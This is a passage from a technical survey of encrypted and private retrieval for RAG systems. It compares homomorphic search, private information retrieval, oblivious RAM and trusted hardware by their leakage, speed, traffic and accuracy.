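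Ranking is harder because a server that can only add and multiply cannot directly compare two encrypted scores. It can approximate the comparison with a long series of multiplications, which is slow, or send the encrypted scores to the client, which decrypts them and picks the best.

In *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026) leave the ranking to the client. They group the vectors in advance to avoid scoring all 1.39 billion in their largest collection. The server scores the query against about 1,000 large groups, and the client decrypts the scores and selects the best 16. The server then scores about 18,000 smaller groups inside those, and the client selects the best 32 or 64. Finally, the server scores the individual vectors in the selected smaller groups. A query involves between 65,000 and 110,000 vectors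 in all.

The server has to know which groups to open, and Isozaki and colleagues found that an observer could recover 72% of the links between neighbouring large groups from this alone. Adding random decoy groups to each request did not solve the problem. When someone repeats a query, the real groups appear again but the decoys change, so the server can discard the decoys. Using the same decoys with a given group every time cut the share of links recovered to about 2%.

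*PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a RAG system that encrypts both documents and queries. In one mode the server approximates the comparisons, and in the other the client decrypts scores and chooses at each step. Searches follow the links of an encrypted graph index, so the server sees which records each search visits. A simulated attacker who watched 10,000 queries recovered 34.7% of the links. When PRAG added 30% dummy searches and rebuilt the index every 1,000 queries, the attacker recovered 1.1%.

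The dummy searches made queries 28% slower, not counting the time spent rebuilding the index. The first build took 398 seconds, so if a rebuild takes as long, doing one every 1,000 queries would add about 0.4 seconds of server time per query. Rebuilding could also weaken SAGE, but only if the host cannot match individual records in the old index to those in the new one. Li and colleagues did not test whether it does.

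PRAG's prototype also exposes text outside the encrypted store. It uses OpenAI's encoder, so OpenAI receives the documents and questions in readable form. Running an open encoder on the client's machine would fix this. After retrieval, the client passes the decrypted passages to a language model, and whoever runs that model can read them. This exposure occurs with every encrypted store whose owner uses someone else's language model.

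### Fetching without revealing which record

Private information retrieval (PIR) lets a client fetch an item without the server learning which one. Suppose a server holds three groups of documents and the client wants the second. The client sends the numbers 0, 1 and 0, each encrypted. The server multiplies each group's contents by its number and adds up the results, which gives an encrypted copy of the second group. The server can't tell which number was the 1. It has to process every group each time, since skipping one would show that the client did not want it.

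*PIR-RAG* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) applies private information retrieval (PIR) to document search. The server sorts the documents into groups and publishes the central point of each. The client embeds the question on its own machine, picks the nearest group, fetches the whole group through PIR, and ranks the documents itself. The server learns neither the question nor the group. Other private search systems return only scores or identifiers, so the client needs further private requests to get the text.

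PIR-RAG protects the person who asks but not the owner of the documents, because the server stores the documents in readable form. It is also hard to combine with permissions. The client receives every document in a group, and the server can't check whether the user may read them because it doesn't know which group was requested. A cardiologist who asked about lithium could download psychiatric letters. The design is better suited to a public collection, such as medical literature, where only the questions are sensitive.

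*RemoteRAG* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an older system that also leaves documents readable, but hides less of the query in order to run faster. The user adds noise to the question's embedding and sends it to the cloud, which picks out, for example, the 160 nearest documents. The user also sends the true embedding under homomorphic encryption. The cloud calculates encrypted distances for only those 160 documents, and the user decrypts the distances and chooses the best five documents.

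Asking for those five documents can reveal the question, since the average of their embeddings may be close to the question's embedding. If that average would be closer to the question's embedding than the noisy embedding is, RemoteRAG uses a protocol called oblivious transfer, in which the cloud sends all 160 documents encrypted and the user can decrypt only five.

The cloud still learns which 160 documents are near the question, and therefore the question's general subject. It may learn more, because the noise is small. In the setting Cheng and colleagues highlight, the noise moves the embedding by 0.03. Gaussian noise at the common level of 0.01 moves a 768-number embedding about nine times as far. Vec2text still scored a BLEU of about 30 on the noisy embeddings, compared with about 50 without noise. Lowering the score to 10 required moving the embedding by 0.2, and the cloud then had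 to process so many documents that the overhead became unacceptable.

Hiding the access pattern of a private, encrypted store requires another technique, oblivious RAM. The client moves and re-encrypts records after each use, so the server can't tell whether two searches read the same record. Wang and colleagues describe Compass, a graph-based search system that works this way, as more private than the alternatives but considerably slower. SAGE does not apply to such systems, since it needs identifiers that the server can follow from one query to the next.

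### Trusted hardware

Some processors can set aside a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The store can decrypt the vectors and run an ordinary search inside this area. Accuracy stays the same, and the search should be much faster than a homomorphic one because the server computes on decrypted vectors.

When the search runs inside a protected area of a chip, the owner depends on the chip's design instead of on mathematics. According to Li and colleagues, the guarantee lasts only as long as the hardware can be trusted, and according to He and colleagues, the provider has to change the structure of its service. The host may also learn which records a search reads by watching which parts of memory the search uses, unless the software makes every search look alike. Li and colleagues also list a system,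 Fortify, that protects the question this way but leaves the documents readable.

### Speed, traffic and accuracy

Homomorphic search had a reputation for being too slow to be practical. In 2025, He and colleagues dismissed it because a query over 4,096 items took nearly two days, a figure they took from a 2023 paper by Bian and co-authors. Recent systems are far faster, largely because they score only a small part of the collection and often let the client do the ranking.

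| System | Collection | Time per query | Traffic per query | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isozaki and colleagues | 1.39 billion image embeddings | about 6 s | not reported | right answer in the top ten for 90% of queries |
| PRAG, server ranks | 100,000 passages | 1.29 s | 4.1 MB | recall 72% |
| PRAG, client ranks | 100,000 passages | 7.91 s | 78.5 MB | recall 74% |
| PIR-RAG | 5,000 documents | 16.84 s | 48–474 MB | nDCG@10 of 0.80 |
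| RemoteRAG | 1 million documents | 0.67 s | 47 KB | same as ordinary search |

The times come from different machines and are only roughly comparable. Isozaki and colleagues used a graphics card, and their six seconds exclude network time and the client's decryption. Their prototype kept the database unencrypted on the server and encrypted vectors as needed. The six seconds come from a repeat run, when those encrypted vectors were already on disk, so they are a fair estimate for a store that encrypts everything in advance. The first run, which included the encryption, took about three and a half times as long.

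The researchers calculated that encrypting all 1.39 billion vectors in advance would require about 71 terabytes of storage, about 25 times the size of the original embeddings. That is about 51 kilobytes per vector, so a hospital with 100,000 chunks would need only about 5 gigabytes. Text embeddings might need more space, because the researchers first shortened their image embeddings from 512 numbers to 128.

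Li and colleagues ran four older encrypted search schemes on the same 100,000 passages as PRAG. The fastest took 166 seconds per query, and the slowest, which makes all its comparisons under encryption, took more than an hour. RemoteRAG is the fastest system in the table because it encrypts the least. Without its noisy first step, scoring a million documents under encryption took 2.72 hours and used 1.43 gigabytes of traffic.

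PIR-RAG's traffic is a serious obstacle, since 474 megabytes would take 38 seconds to download at 100 megabits per second. Its search quality was also lower than that of a graph-based alternative the researchers built for comparison. The alternative scored an nDCG@10 of 0.90 in 13 seconds but returned no document text.

PRAG is fast enough for a doctor to use, but it misses more than a quarter of the passages it should find. Letting the client rank the results removes the approximate comparisons but raised recall by only two percentage points, so most of the loss probably comes from how PRAG builds and searches its index. Its developers might be able to improve that without weakening the encryption.
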